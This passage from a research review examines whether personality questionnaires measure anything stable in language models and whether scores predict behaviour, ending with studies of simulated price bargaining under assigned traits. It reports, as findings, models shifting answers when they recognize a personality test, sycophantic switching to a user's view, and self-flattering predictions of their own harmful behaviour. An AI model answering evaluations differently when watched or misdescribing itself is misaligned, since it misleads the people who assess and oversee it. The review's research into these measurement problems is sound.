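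The objection also applies to larger and more recent models. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues asked each model the items one after another in a single conversation, and repeated this with 250 random orders. Temperature was 0 in the main tests, so the differences came from the order. Larger models were steadier, but even for those with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same item had a standard deviation above 0.3 points.

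That figure is for single items, and a trait score averages about nine. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the trait score would be only about 0.1. They may not be independent, because an early answer can shift several later ones in the same direction, so the true value is probably between 0.1 and 0.3. Among people, agreeableness scores have a standard deviation of roughly 0.64 on a similar five-point scale, so reordering would move a large model's score by between a sixth and a half of the standard deviation among people. A very agreeable profile would still look agreeable, but a ranking of several similar models could easily change.

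Tosato and colleagues rewrote questionnaire items that make little sense for a program, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers varied just as much. Letting models reason in writing before they answered generally increased the variation. The researchers think this is because a model produces a different justification each time, which then leads to a different number.

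### Agreeing with opposite statements

Someone who agrees that they are extraverted should disagree that they are introverted. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, checked this on a 50-item questionnaire. They flipped the reverse-scored items, averaged the two kinds of item separately, and subtracted one average from the other:

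agreement bias = average of ordinary items − average of flipped reverse-scored items

A consistent respondent has a bias near 0. Someone who strongly agrees with everything averages 5 on the ordinary items and 1 on the flipped ones, for a bias of 4. The average bias was close to 0 among about a million people who took the test online. It was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which is extreme by human standards, and 0.6 for GPT-4. About one person in nine has a bias as large as GPT-4's, so GPT-4's result alone proves little.

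A balanced questionnaire keeps this bias from inflating the average, but can also hide the bias. A model that answers 4 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" scores a 4 on the first item and, because the second is reverse-scored, a 2 on the second. Its average of 3 looks like that of a moderately extraverted person, although its two answers contradict each other. Anyone reporting a middling score for a model should therefore also report how it answered each kind of item.

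### Answers that lean towards the desirable

Social desirability bias, a tendency to give the answers people approve of, could explain why tuned models look open, agreeable and calm, which a tendency to agree cannot. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested for this bias by varying how many items of a 100-item questionnaire appeared in one prompt, with each batch in a fresh conversation.

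| GPT-4's score | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

When items were presented in batches, every score moved in the socially desirable direction, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. The most likely reason is that models can recognize a personality test from a batch of items. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality questionnaire from five items more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items at once, even when the prompt contained only one item.

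Salecha and colleagues tried to remove the shift in scores. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference, but reversing the wording of every item roughly halved the shift, to 0.54 standard deviations. Cronbach's alpha, the usual check on a questionnaire, stayed above .8 for each trait throughout, so it did not reveal the problem.

Two careful research groups could report GPT-4's agreeableness as 3.64 and 4.41 just because they put different numbers of items in a prompt. Answers that describe an assistant as considerate and calm may be accurate if it was trained to be that way, but that doesn't settle which column of the table is GPT-4's default profile.

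The same bias could explain one of the findings by Han and colleagues. In tuned models, high scores on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness went with better self-regulation, and high neuroticism went with worse. They read this as a coherent, human-like profile, but a general tendency to give good-sounding answers would produce the same pattern. It would also explain why extraversion had the largest coefficient, even though studies of people disagree about whether extraverts regulate themselves better.

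### Whether the five traits are there

Psychologists derived the Big Five using factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. In people, the 60 items of the BFI-2 questionnaire fall into five groups. Sühr and colleagues checked whether the same groups appear in models' answers. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer as 100 different characters, each described by a few facts, such as being a vegan who practises yoga daily. None of the models reproduced the five groups, though GPT-4 came closest.

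They then measured how well the human pattern fits the models' answers, using an index on which .95 or more counts as acceptable. With each trait split into its three narrower parts, the fit was .90 for people, .50 to .55 for GPT-4 and .39 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's alpha was still at least .90, slightly higher than the .87 for people, but alpha can be high even if all 60 items follow a single underlying tendency.

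The technical name for the missing property is measurement invariance. In its simplest form, an answer *x* depends on the trait *w* through

*x* = λ*w* + ε

where λ is how strongly the item reflects the trait, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. A score means the same thing in two populations only if this relation is the same in both. If it isn't, according to *Position* (2025), a paper calling for tests designed specifically for AI, then either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, supposing they have one. In practice, nobody can assume that a model scoring 4.2 on agreeableness is as agreeable as a person scoring 4.2.

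The experiment has weaknesses. A hundred respondents are few for a 60-item analysis, which tends to make the fit look worse. The fact that a character does yoga is also weak evidence of whether they are anxious or organised, so the five traits had little chance to separate. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that a longer questionnaire or a better model might give better results. The results of Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that both help. However, their correlations of about .4 between different traits point to milder blurring of the same kind.

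Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things that chat models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. The answers from 25 models fell into five groups, covering responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The same groups appeared in both halves of the data, but none corresponded reliably to a Big Five trait. So models may well differ consistently in how they describe themselves without differing on the traits that distinguish people.

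Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these findings. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes the literature as supporting valid and reliable personality tests for models, with desirability bias as the main reservation. The evidence that models answer consistently within a test is much stronger than the evidence that the test measures the same thing in a model as in a person.

### Later runs, longer conversations and newer versions

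Models' answers barely change when the same test is repeated. Sühr and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when not assigned characters, gave the same answer to most items at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The answers varied too little for a factor analysis. On the questionnaire Contreras wrote, scores from different runs correlated at .965 or more.

Changing the type of question undid this. Contreras had also written items that describe a situation and offer four responses, aimed at the same tendencies as the direct statements. The 25 models ranked in unrelated orders on the two formats, with an average correlation of −.067. Each tendency had only five situations, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. But if both formats had measured the same stable disposition well, the correlation should have been clearly positive.

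Answers may also shift over a long conversation, which matters for bargaining because it takes many turns. Tosato and colleagues found that keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made models under 50 billion parameters much less consistent, but made the four larger models they tested more consistent. However, the earlier turns were items from the same questionnaire, which is little like a long negotiation. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, cite a 2025 study by Bhandari and colleagues in which models drifted back towards neutral patterns during a discussion. They also cite 2024 work by Bodroža and colleagues that found poor test-retest reliability in leading models, so answers can change even when the questionnaire is simply repeated.

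A new version of a model can also respond differently to the same test. When Salecha and colleagues put ten items in each prompt instead of one, Llama 2's answers shifted by 0.18 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98, so the difference between the two versions depends on the format. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models described themselves more favourably, sometimes beyond the range usual in people. A developer who switches to a larger model may therefore change the personality profile without intending to.

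Researchers have shown that one version of a model usually produces nearly the same scores when given the same items in the same format, but not that the scores stay similar after a change of format, a long conversation or an upgrade. A default profile therefore describes a particular model under particular test conditions, and a study that relates it to bargaining should measure it in at least two formats before treating it as a trait.

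## Do a model's questionnaire scores predict what it does?

The studies that directly compare a chat model's questionnaire scores with its behaviour used card games, moral dilemmas, factual questions and everyday user requests. None used bargaining, so anything they imply about negotiation is an inference. They do show whether the scores predict any behaviour at all, which researchers need to know before using them to predict something as complicated as a negotiation.

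### Big Five scores and four simple tasks

Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, then had the same models do four tasks adapted from psychology experiments. Six of the models had at most 8 billion parameters. The other six were much larger and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

- Risk: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards pay and bad cards cost.
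- Bias: it pairs words for two social groups, such as typically White and typically Black names, with words like "good" and "bad".
- Honesty: it answers factual questions and states its confidence, then states its confidence again on review. The researchers scored how well the first figure matched its accuracy, and how close the two figures were.
- Sycophancy: it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposite opinion. Switching to the user's side counts as sycophantic.

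Han and colleagues used research on people to predict the direction of the link between each trait and task. For example, agreeable people tend to conform, so a model that scores high on agreeableness should conform more often. About 24 percent of the links were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those went in the predicted direction, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

The larger models did somewhat better. The share of links that ran in the same direction as in people was 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen3 235B clearly beat chance. Even if none of the 12 models were better than chance, the probability that at least one would appear to be is about one in four.

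Each model did each task only 27 times. If the true correlation between a trait and behaviour were .20, 27 runs would detect it only about 17 percent of the time, but the estimated correlation would have the right sign about 84 percent of the time. The small sample could therefore explain why few links were significant, but not why their directions looked random.

Han and colleagues then told the models to be agreeable and tested whether this changed their questionnaire answers and behaviour. They used a regression to predict from the models' scores whether the prompt contained the instruction. Self-reported agreeableness had a coefficient of 3.95, meaning that the odds were about 52 times higher for each standard deviation increase in the score. The coefficient for sycophancy, the behavioural measure, was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03. A similar instruction to show self-control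 raised self-reported self-regulation but had no reliable effect on how many cards the models turned over.

These null results are less general than they look. Across the three prompt styles the researchers tried, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, with at least one significant effect. They had also picked the two tasks with the most counterintuitive results in the first experiment. An agreeable person can disagree politely about a moral dilemma, so the instruction to be agreeable didn't clearly require a different answer. Assigned agreeableness did change GPT-4's performance in the disputes that Kwon and colleagues simulated.

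### Asking about one specific intention

Broad traits predict single acts poorly even in people, so Kocielnik and colleagues also tried narrower questions, each about one intended behaviour, such as deferring to others when uncertain. They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, on versions of the same four tasks.

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do for people. The average correlation was .40 over the risk, honesty and sycophancy tasks. Adding the bias task lowers the average to .25, because models produced more biased pairings in runs where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this reversal, since people who try hard to suppress a prejudice sometimes show more of it. But the usual correlation in people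 is weakly positive, while the models' was −.59.

The average also hides large differences between models. The correlation was .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the direction found in one model may not hold for another, even from the same developer.

Big Five scores did not predict the models' behavior, even when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three showed significant correlations, about one fewer than expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the predicted direction. With 54 runs per combination, about 27 of the 88 would have been significant if every true correlation were .20, the usual upper limit for people. This null result is therefore much stronger evidence than the null results from small studies of human negotiators.

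### Consistency that the conversation produces

Kocielnik and colleagues also put the questions and the task in separate conversations, with the same settings but no record of the earlier answers. The first two columns of numbers below are correlations between answers to the specific questions and behaviour. The last column shows how closely behaviour matched across the two arrangements.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match in behaviour |
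|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Risk | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

For sycophancy, the link disappeared completely. Answers and behaviour can correlate within conversations even if a model has no particular tendency to stick to its opinion or to give way. Asked whether it intends to stick to its own judgement, such a model might by chance answer 5 in one conversation and 2 in another. When the dilemma arrives, that answer is still part of the text from which the model works out its next words, and sticking to its opinion fits better with a 5 than with a 2. Over many conversations, the answers will therefore correlate with the behaviour.

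Asking a model a question can also change what it does. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it, as if the question were a mild instruction.

People also try to act in line with what they have just said, but unlike a model in a new conversation, they remember saying it the next day. The models' descriptions of their own sycophancy were fairly consistent across the two arrangements (a correlation of .59), but their actual sycophancy in one was unrelated to that in the other. For Qwen3 235B, actual sycophancy in the two arrangements had a correlation of −.96, so the settings that made it most deferential with the questions present made it least deferential without them.

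Honesty is the best candidate for a lasting link between scores and behavior, since most of its correlation remained after the separation. The bias link also remained, but it was reversed, so a forecaster would have to know that in advance to use it. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a reliably positive correlation across the tasks, while Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14.

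When the models played 30 characters, their self-descriptions became steadier in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. But the correlation between self-description and behavior rose only to .09 for sycophancy in separate conversations, and it fell to .38 for honesty.

### A questionnaire about what chat models do

Most of these tests compare different runs of the same model, but someone choosing between models needs to know whether the one that describes itself as more cautious really is more cautious than the others. Kocielnik and colleagues mention that differences between models' self-descriptions went with differences in their behaviour, and suggest that questionnaires could help people choose a model. Contreras tested this idea on 25 models and found much less support for it.

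Contreras wrote the questionnaire about things that chat models do, so if it failed to predict behaviour, the reason could not be that its traits were borrowed from people. Each model replied five times to each of 20 ordinary user requests, for 2,500 replies in total. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the questionnaire's five traits, and three AI models rated all 2,500.

The average correlation between a model's description of itself and people's ratings of it was .09, with a confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Noise in the ratings was not the main reason the correlation was so low. Contreras estimated that a perfect questionnaire could have correlated with the ratings at between .55 and .78, depending on the trait, and the human and AI ratings correlated with each other at .51.

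People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, but their ratings correlated at −.14 with the models' questionnaire scores. Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire score for guardedness was slightly below the average model's, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of .40, but the questionnaire scores hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12). They seem to track whether people felt that a reply included things nobody had asked for.

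Each model's rating on a trait was an average of individual ratings, and the median number of ratings averaged was 37. So even if a trait predicts only average behaviour, that doesn't explain the poor predictions.

The estimates for single traits are imprecise because there are only 25 models, some of them closely related. The interval for verbosity runs from −.18 to .70. For the two traits that are probably most relevant to bargaining, the intervals are −.33 to .47 (boldness) and −.54 to .23 (deference), so a moderate link is still possible for either.

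Contreras also found that models' self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with AI judges' ratings but only at .18 with people's ratings of the same replies. A developer who relied on the AI judges could therefore conclude that the questionnaire worked, even though its scores were only weakly related to people's ratings.

### Tasks that researchers first tried on people

Another possible objection is that turning over cards has little to do with a person's character either. To address this, Yang and colleagues first tested the tasks in ActTraitBench on people. They wrote short scenarios, each aimed at one of the narrower traits in the BFI-2. The respondent gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 turns the number and explanation into a score from 1 to 5.

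The researchers tried the scenarios on up to 94 people, rewrote those where people's responses didn't track their questionnaire scores, and kept 11 after three rounds. In the final set, the correlations ranged from .21 for trust to .54 for productiveness. These are probably too high, because the researchers kept the scenarios that happened to work and did not test them on a new group. The two weakest correlations were for trust and compassion, the two facets of agreeableness in the set.

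Yang and colleagues then measured the gap between questionnaire scores (*K*) and behaviour scores (*D*) as the average squared difference over the five traits:

gap = average of (*K* − *D*)²

The gap between questionnaire and behaviour scores was 0.445 for people, which corresponds to a typical difference of about two thirds of a point. Among the 14 models, it was 0.283 for GPT-4o, 0.505 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.834 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.170 for MiniMax M2.5. Newer and larger models did not generally have smaller gaps. Thirteen of the 14 scored lower on neuroticism in the questionnaire than in their behaviour.

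A small gap doesn't mean that the questionnaire predicts behaviour. The smallest gap, 0.189, was for Qwen3 1.7B, a tiny model that scored near the middle of the scale on both measures. Gaps could also be large because every model's questionnaire score was too high by the same amount, and the questionnaire would then still rank the models correctly.

The scores that Yang and colleagues published for each model allow a more direct check. Across the 14 models, questionnaire and behaviour scores correlate at .45 for conscientiousness, .07 for openness, −.10 for agreeableness, −.17 for extraversion and −.42 for neuroticism. The average is about −.03. With so few models, a correlation has to reach .53 to be statistically significant, and none of these does. Taken together, they provide no evidence that the questionnaire ranks models correctly, even on tasks chosen because questionnaire scores predict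 how people behave in them.

Yang and colleagues also told the models to be high or low on each trait, with target scores of 4 and 2. In 12 of the 14 models, questionnaire answers came closer to the targets than behaviour did. Behaviour still changed, missing the targets by about 0.59 points on average, whereas a model that ignored the instruction would miss the two targets by an average of at least one point. Some of that change may be only in the written explanations, where a model can express the assigned trait in words.

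The average gap shrank by 21 percent in 13 models when, before choosing, each model had to write down its personality, say which traits mattered in the situation, and plan a consistent response. In a comparison on seven models, simply reminding the model of its persona gave most of the benefit. Both methods put a description of the personality back into the text just before the model acts, so they probably work the same way as the questionnaire answers that Kocielnik and colleagues left in the conversation.

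### Why the scores predict so little

Measuring the wrong traits is probably part of the problem, since specific questions about honesty predicted behaviour much better than the Big Five did, even in separate conversations. It can't be the whole problem, because Contreras used traits taken from models' own behaviour and still found almost no link.

The scores may also contain very little information about any trait. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), Meyer, Garcia and Wulff gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. A tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, whatever the statement, accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. Apart from this tendency, the models differ little on the traits themselves, so there is little basis for predicting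 differences in their behaviour.

The measured gap between what models say and what they do also depends partly on the answer options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. Allowing "no preference" as an answer to the abstract questions raised the correlation between the two considerably, because it filtered out weak preferences. Allowing it in the scenarios lowered the correlation to around zero or below.

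Models can have stable tendencies that their questionnaire scores do not capture. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), behavioural profiles from two halves of the same set of scenarios correlated at .93, yet the profiles differed from the models' questionnaire scores by an average of 22.7 percentage points. This makes it harder to argue that models' behaviour is too erratic to predict.

The remaining possibility is that training shapes how a model describes itself separately from how it acts. The most direct evidence comes from *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), which used a method called steering to change what happens inside the models. A model works out its next word using long lists of numbers, and researchers can find a pattern in those numbers that separates, say, descriptions of daring people from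 descriptions of cautious ones. They then add that pattern while the model answers a questionnaire or plays a game. Because they make the same change both times, a mismatch between the model's answers and its play can't come from giving it a different prompt each time.

Patterns taken from personality descriptions changed the models' self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and their behaviour in none of 40. Patterns taken from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on self-reports. Patterns taken from direct instructions, such as to flip as many cards as possible, changed both, but only 32 percent of their effect on behaviour remained after the researchers removed cues from the wording, mainly words about quantity. The researchers could also combine patterns to make a model report more caution while taking more risk. The experiment covered only risk-taking,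 in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that the largest models work the same way.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested much stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They measured how often 12 models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure in many situations. They then compared several ways of predicting those rates.

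| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | .16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test items | .24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the items | .28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the items | .35 |
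| Other models' measured behaviour | .53 |

A model's answers about itself were no better than its answers about AI agents in general, and stronger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. Models did, however, give more flattering answers about themselves. On tests where a high rate was harmful, they predicted a rate about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar think that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text, and that training does not specifically push them to learn their own habits.

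*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) offers a related explanation. One of its two processes restricts what a model attributes to itself, such as distress or flaws, but the model can still write the same things when answering as a simulated person. This difference exists before the later stages of training, which then stabilise it.

Self-flattery doesn't explain every gap between models' scores and their behavior, however. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, the largest gap was for acting rashly when upset, and the models often described themselves as more prone to this than they were.

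The best-supported of these explanations is that a model's self-description is shaped separately from its behavior. Unlike the others, it explains why a persona prompt changes questionnaire answers more reliably than choices, and why a questionnaire written for models still fails to predict behavior. The weaknesses of the questionnaires probably lower the correlations further.

### Forecasting a negotiation

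A model's default profile is currently a poor basis for predicting how it will bargain. If the average correlation that Contreras found also held for bargaining, the higher-scoring of two models would show more of the behaviour about 53 times in 100, or about 56 at the top of the confidence interval.

Specific questions, such as whether the model will refuse any price below a stated limit, might predict its behavior better. Researchers would have to ask them in a separate conversation, because otherwise the answer becomes part of the prompt and can influence the negotiation. If a company asks its purchasing agent whether it will hold firm on price and then lets it negotiate in the same conversation, the agent may well hold firm because of its earlier answer, and the company learns little about what it will do in the next negotiation.

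Models' answers to questions about money may be especially unreliable. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices in the last round of several games with those predicted from their stated preferences. The most consistent mismatch involved the model's own payoff, which a negotiator has to weigh against reaching a deal.

A model's behaviour in a different game is not a reliable guide to how it negotiates either. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Models that cooperated more in that game did not demand less when bargaining over how to divide a sum.

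The more reliable method is to run trial negotiations. These should closely resemble the real ones, because the behavioural profiles in *Your LLM, Your Style* correlated at only .76 on average, and .37 in the worst case, when the register of the scenarios changed. A company can repeat the same negotiation a hundred times with a model, which, unlike a person, won't remember the earlier runs.

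## Simulated price bargaining with assigned traits

A model's default personality profile is a poor guide to how it will bargain, so most researchers who study personality in simulated bargaining assign a profile instead. They have two models negotiate a price and test whether it changes with the assigned personality. Researchers can set a model's personality at will, which they can't do with a person.

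*How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?* (Huang and Hadfi, 2024) introduced the design that later studies copied. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reused it to study anchoring. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) used the same method of assigning traits in disputes between newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

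### How the standard experiment works

1. A program draws a level for each Big Five trait at random. There are six levels, three on the negative side of the trait and three on the positive side.
2. The program turns the levels into adjectives from a list of 70 pairs of opposites that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published in 1992. For agreeableness the list includes "stingy" and "generous". The program picks three adjectives per trait, and adds "very" for the strongest level and "a bit" for the weakest. All 15 go into the prompt in random order, with an instruction to reflect this personality in the negotiation.
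3. The two models get something to trade, one of 60 goods from CraigslistBargain, a collection of haggling dialogues from an online platform. The seller learns its listing price and the buyer learns what it would like to pay. Neither sees the other's figure.
4. The seller opens with "Hi, how can I help you?" and the two take turns.
5. After every message, a separate model reads the dialogue and extracts the price on offer, the speaker's strategy, and whether someone has accepted or walked away. If neither has happened after 20 rounds, the negotiation counts as a failure.

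In the main experiment, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 played both sides and extracted the offers. Huang and Hadfi collected 1,499 dialogues this way. The dialogues averaged 7 rounds, compared with 8.5 in the human dialogues, but contained two and a half times as many words.

Before the bargaining, Huang and Hadfi gave a 50-item personality questionnaire to 300 models with random profiles. For GPT-4, the assigned level of each trait correlated with the matching score at .73 to .78. This confirms that the model interpreted the adjectives correctly, but like questionnaire results generally, it's weak evidence about bargaining. GPT-3.5's correlations were similar (.59 to .84), yet they judged that the model hardly showed the traits when it bargained.

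The six levels may also be unevenly spaced. Vaccaro and Curhan warn that equal steps in a prompt need not produce equal steps in behaviour, so "very stingy" may be much further from "stingy" than "stingy" is from "a bit stingy". Huang and Hadfi use rank correlations, which avoid most of this problem because they only require the levels to be in the right order.

### What agreeable sellers earned

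The main outcome is utility, which measures how close the final price came to what each side wanted:

seller's utility = (price − seller's reservation price) / (seller's ideal price − seller's reservation price)

buyer's utility = (buyer's reservation price − price) / (buyer's reservation price − buyer's ideal price)

A seller with an ideal price of 100 and a reservation price of 70 who sells at 85 has a utility of .5. The researchers did not tell the models any reservation prices, but calculated them from the two sides' ideal prices. In the version that Takenami and colleagues describe, each side's reservation price lies 70 percent of the way from its own ideal price to the other side's. Because a model does not know its reservation price, it can agree to a price beyond it without making a mistake, and its utility is then negative.

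Huang and Hadfi repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and with Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. The table shows how agreeableness correlated with each outcome.

| Outcome | GPT-4 sellers | GPT-4 buyers | Llama 3 sellers | Llama 3 buyers | GPT-3.5 sellers | GPT-3.5 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own utility | −.262 | −.056 | −.252 | −.236 | −.117 | −.190 |
| Concession rate | .261 | .051 | .153 | .118 | .215 | .064 |
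| Number of rounds | −.223 | −.136 | −.151 | −.177 | −.188 | −.369 |
| Deal reached | .052 | .065 | .121 | .055 | .132 | .263 |
| Joint utility | .118 | .054 | −.158 | .151 | −.065 | .042 |

The correlations in the first four rows have the same direction in all three models and both roles. Agreeable models got worse prices, scored as more conceding, finished sooner and closed more deals. Of these 24 correlations, 19 are significant at the 5 percent level. The paper states that GPT-3.5 showed no significant correlations, but its table marks eight as significant across the five traits, including −.369 for agreeable buyers, which is larger in magnitude than any GPT-4 correlation.

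Even the largest GPT-4 effect on utility is modest. At a correlation of −.262, the more agreeable of two sellers would still get the better result about 42 times in 100. But the correlation is about four times the −.06 that Barry and Friedman found for agreeable human sellers. Part of that difference comes from how Huang and Hadfi sampled the profiles. They made "very stingy" sellers as common as mildly stingy ones, whereas most people are near the middle, and a wider spread of a trait produces a larger correlation even if the trait's effect is the same.

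### Joint utility without joint gains

Joint utility, in the last row of the table, sounds like a measure of value created for both sides, but haggling over one price creates none. The formula multiplies the seller's distance from its reservation price by the buyer's distance from its own:

joint utility = (price − seller's reservation price) × (buyer's reservation price − price) / (distance between the two reservation prices)²

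It reaches its maximum of .25 when the price is midway between the two limits, so it measures how evenly the parties split the surplus. The results for agreeable sellers had opposite signs in GPT-4 and Llama 3, probably because the two models' prices usually ended up on opposite sides of the midpoint. Under Takenami and colleagues' rule, each side has a utility of about .29 at the midpoint. In their runs without deliberate anchoring, sellers averaged .37 with a later version of GPT-4 and .15 with Llama 3. A GPT-4 seller who gives ground therefore usually moves the price towards the middle, while a Llama 3 seller moves it further away.

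This doesn't explain everything. If it did, agreeable GPT-4 buyers would have lowered joint utility, but they raised it very slightly. Still, it makes the positive correlation for GPT-4 sellers poor evidence that agreeable models are better at reaching deals that benefit both sides.

### A concession rate that depends on length

The concession rate adds up a term for every offer the seller makes:

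seller's concession rate = sum over all offers of log[(ideal price − offer) / (ideal price − reservation price)]

The fraction inside the logarithm is the share of the possible concession that the seller has made by that point. It is 0 at the ideal price and 1 at the reservation price. The logarithm is negative when the fraction is below 1 and approaches zero as the fraction approaches 1, so a total closer to zero is supposed to indicate a seller who concedes more.

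Take three sellers, each with an ideal price of 100 and a reservation price of 70.

| Offers | Terms in the sum | Concession rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95, 90, 85 | −1.79, −1.10, −0.69 | −3.58 |
| 95, 85 | −1.79, −0.69 | −2.48 |
| 95, 90, 80 | −1.79, −1.10, −0.41 | −3.30 |

The first two sellers end at the same offer, but the second counts as much more conceding because it made one fewer offer. The third seller went 5 lower than the second and still counts as less conceding, so it is hard to defend the gap between the first two by saying that the second conceded faster. Every extra offer between the two limits adds another negative number, however generous the offer is.

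This matters for agreeable sellers because their dialogues were shorter. Even if they had conceded as much as other sellers, the formula would tend to give them higher concession rates, so part of the .261 correlation probably comes from dialogue length. Huang and Hadfi acknowledge that the estimate depends on the number of rounds. Dividing the sum by the number of offers would remove most of the problem. The first two sellers would then have almost the same score, −1.19 and −1.24.

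The formula also has no value for an offer at or above the ideal price, because it would require the logarithm of zero or a negative number. The toughest sellers made such offers. In one dialogue that Huang and Hadfi print, a very disagreeable seller with a listing price of $50 told the buyer that the price was $80, and sold at $60. In another, the buyer of a $160 phone explained that it was for an elderly parent, and the seller answered that "this isn't a charity" and never moved from $160.

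The finding about utility doesn't have these faults, since it depends only on the final price. Agreeable sellers did sell for less, but the experiment doesn't establish whether they made larger concessions, made them earlier, or asked for less at the start.

### The other four traits

For GPT-4, all ten correlations between agreeableness and the outcomes were significant, compared with 11 of the 40 for the other traits. The largest of those 11 was a correlation of .127 between conscientiousness and sellers' utility. Huang and Hadfi present this as agreeing with Barry and Friedman, who found almost no link between conscientiousness and gain. The same correlation was only .028 in both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

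The effects of neuroticism and openness were also inconsistent. Neurotic GPT-4 sellers did very slightly better (.064). In Llama 3, neurotic buyers did better (.163), but neuroticism did not affect sellers. Open GPT-3.5 sellers did worse (−.220), but openness made no difference to GPT-4 sellers.

Extraversion had no reliable effect on utility for buyers or sellers in any of the three models, whereas extraverted buyers lost money in Barry and Friedman's price negotiation. Extraverted buyers did close somewhat more deals in all three models (.072 in GPT-4, .208 in GPT-3.5 and .089 in Llama 3, where the effect was only marginally significant).

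### Better terms, fewer deals

Negotiators can do badly by failing to agree as well as by getting a poor price. Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, used games in which players failed to agree often enough to matter. They gave GPT-4 Turbo ten personalities, each high or low on one trait, and had every personality play every other in both roles. In 1,000 games the players tried to divide $100. In another 500 they tried to divide ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes, which one player valued at $1, $2 and $3 each and the other at $3, $2 and $1. If they had not agreed after six rounds, both got nothing.

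When the players agreed on how to divide the $100, disagreeable models were among those that got the most. Against agreeable opponents, they averaged $67 when they made the first offer and $59 when they responded first. But they also failed to agree more often than most, and when Noh and Chang counted those failures as zero, the agreeable models did better. For example, a negotiator who got $65 in half of all games and nothing in the rest would average $32.50, while one who got $45 in eight games out of ten would average $36.

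The $100 game was played only ten times for each combination of personalities and roles, and fewer than ten of those games ended in a deal, so the difference between $67 and $59 may be luck. The pattern across all opponents is better supported.

The disagreeable models lost most of their advantage when the players traded fruit and crepes. Splitting everything equally gives each player $30. If each instead takes all ten of its favourite item and they share the bananas, both get $40. Agreeable models found such trades more reliably, and their average payoffs from completed deals were close to those of disagreeable models. The overall agreement rate rose from 64.3 percent in the $100 game to 89.0 percent in this one.

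Of the 130 games over several items that reached the last round, 64 ended without a deal, although accepting any offer worth more than zero would have been better than no deal. Noh and Chang call this vindictive, and people also turn down offers they find insulting. But the prompt may have contributed. It showed every model a sample turn in which the player asks for 6 apples, 5 bananas and 6 crepes, says it won't accept a worse offer, and explains privately that it is trying to "lowball" its opponent. A model that imitates the sample may present its own demands as final and then be less likely to concede, whatever its personality.

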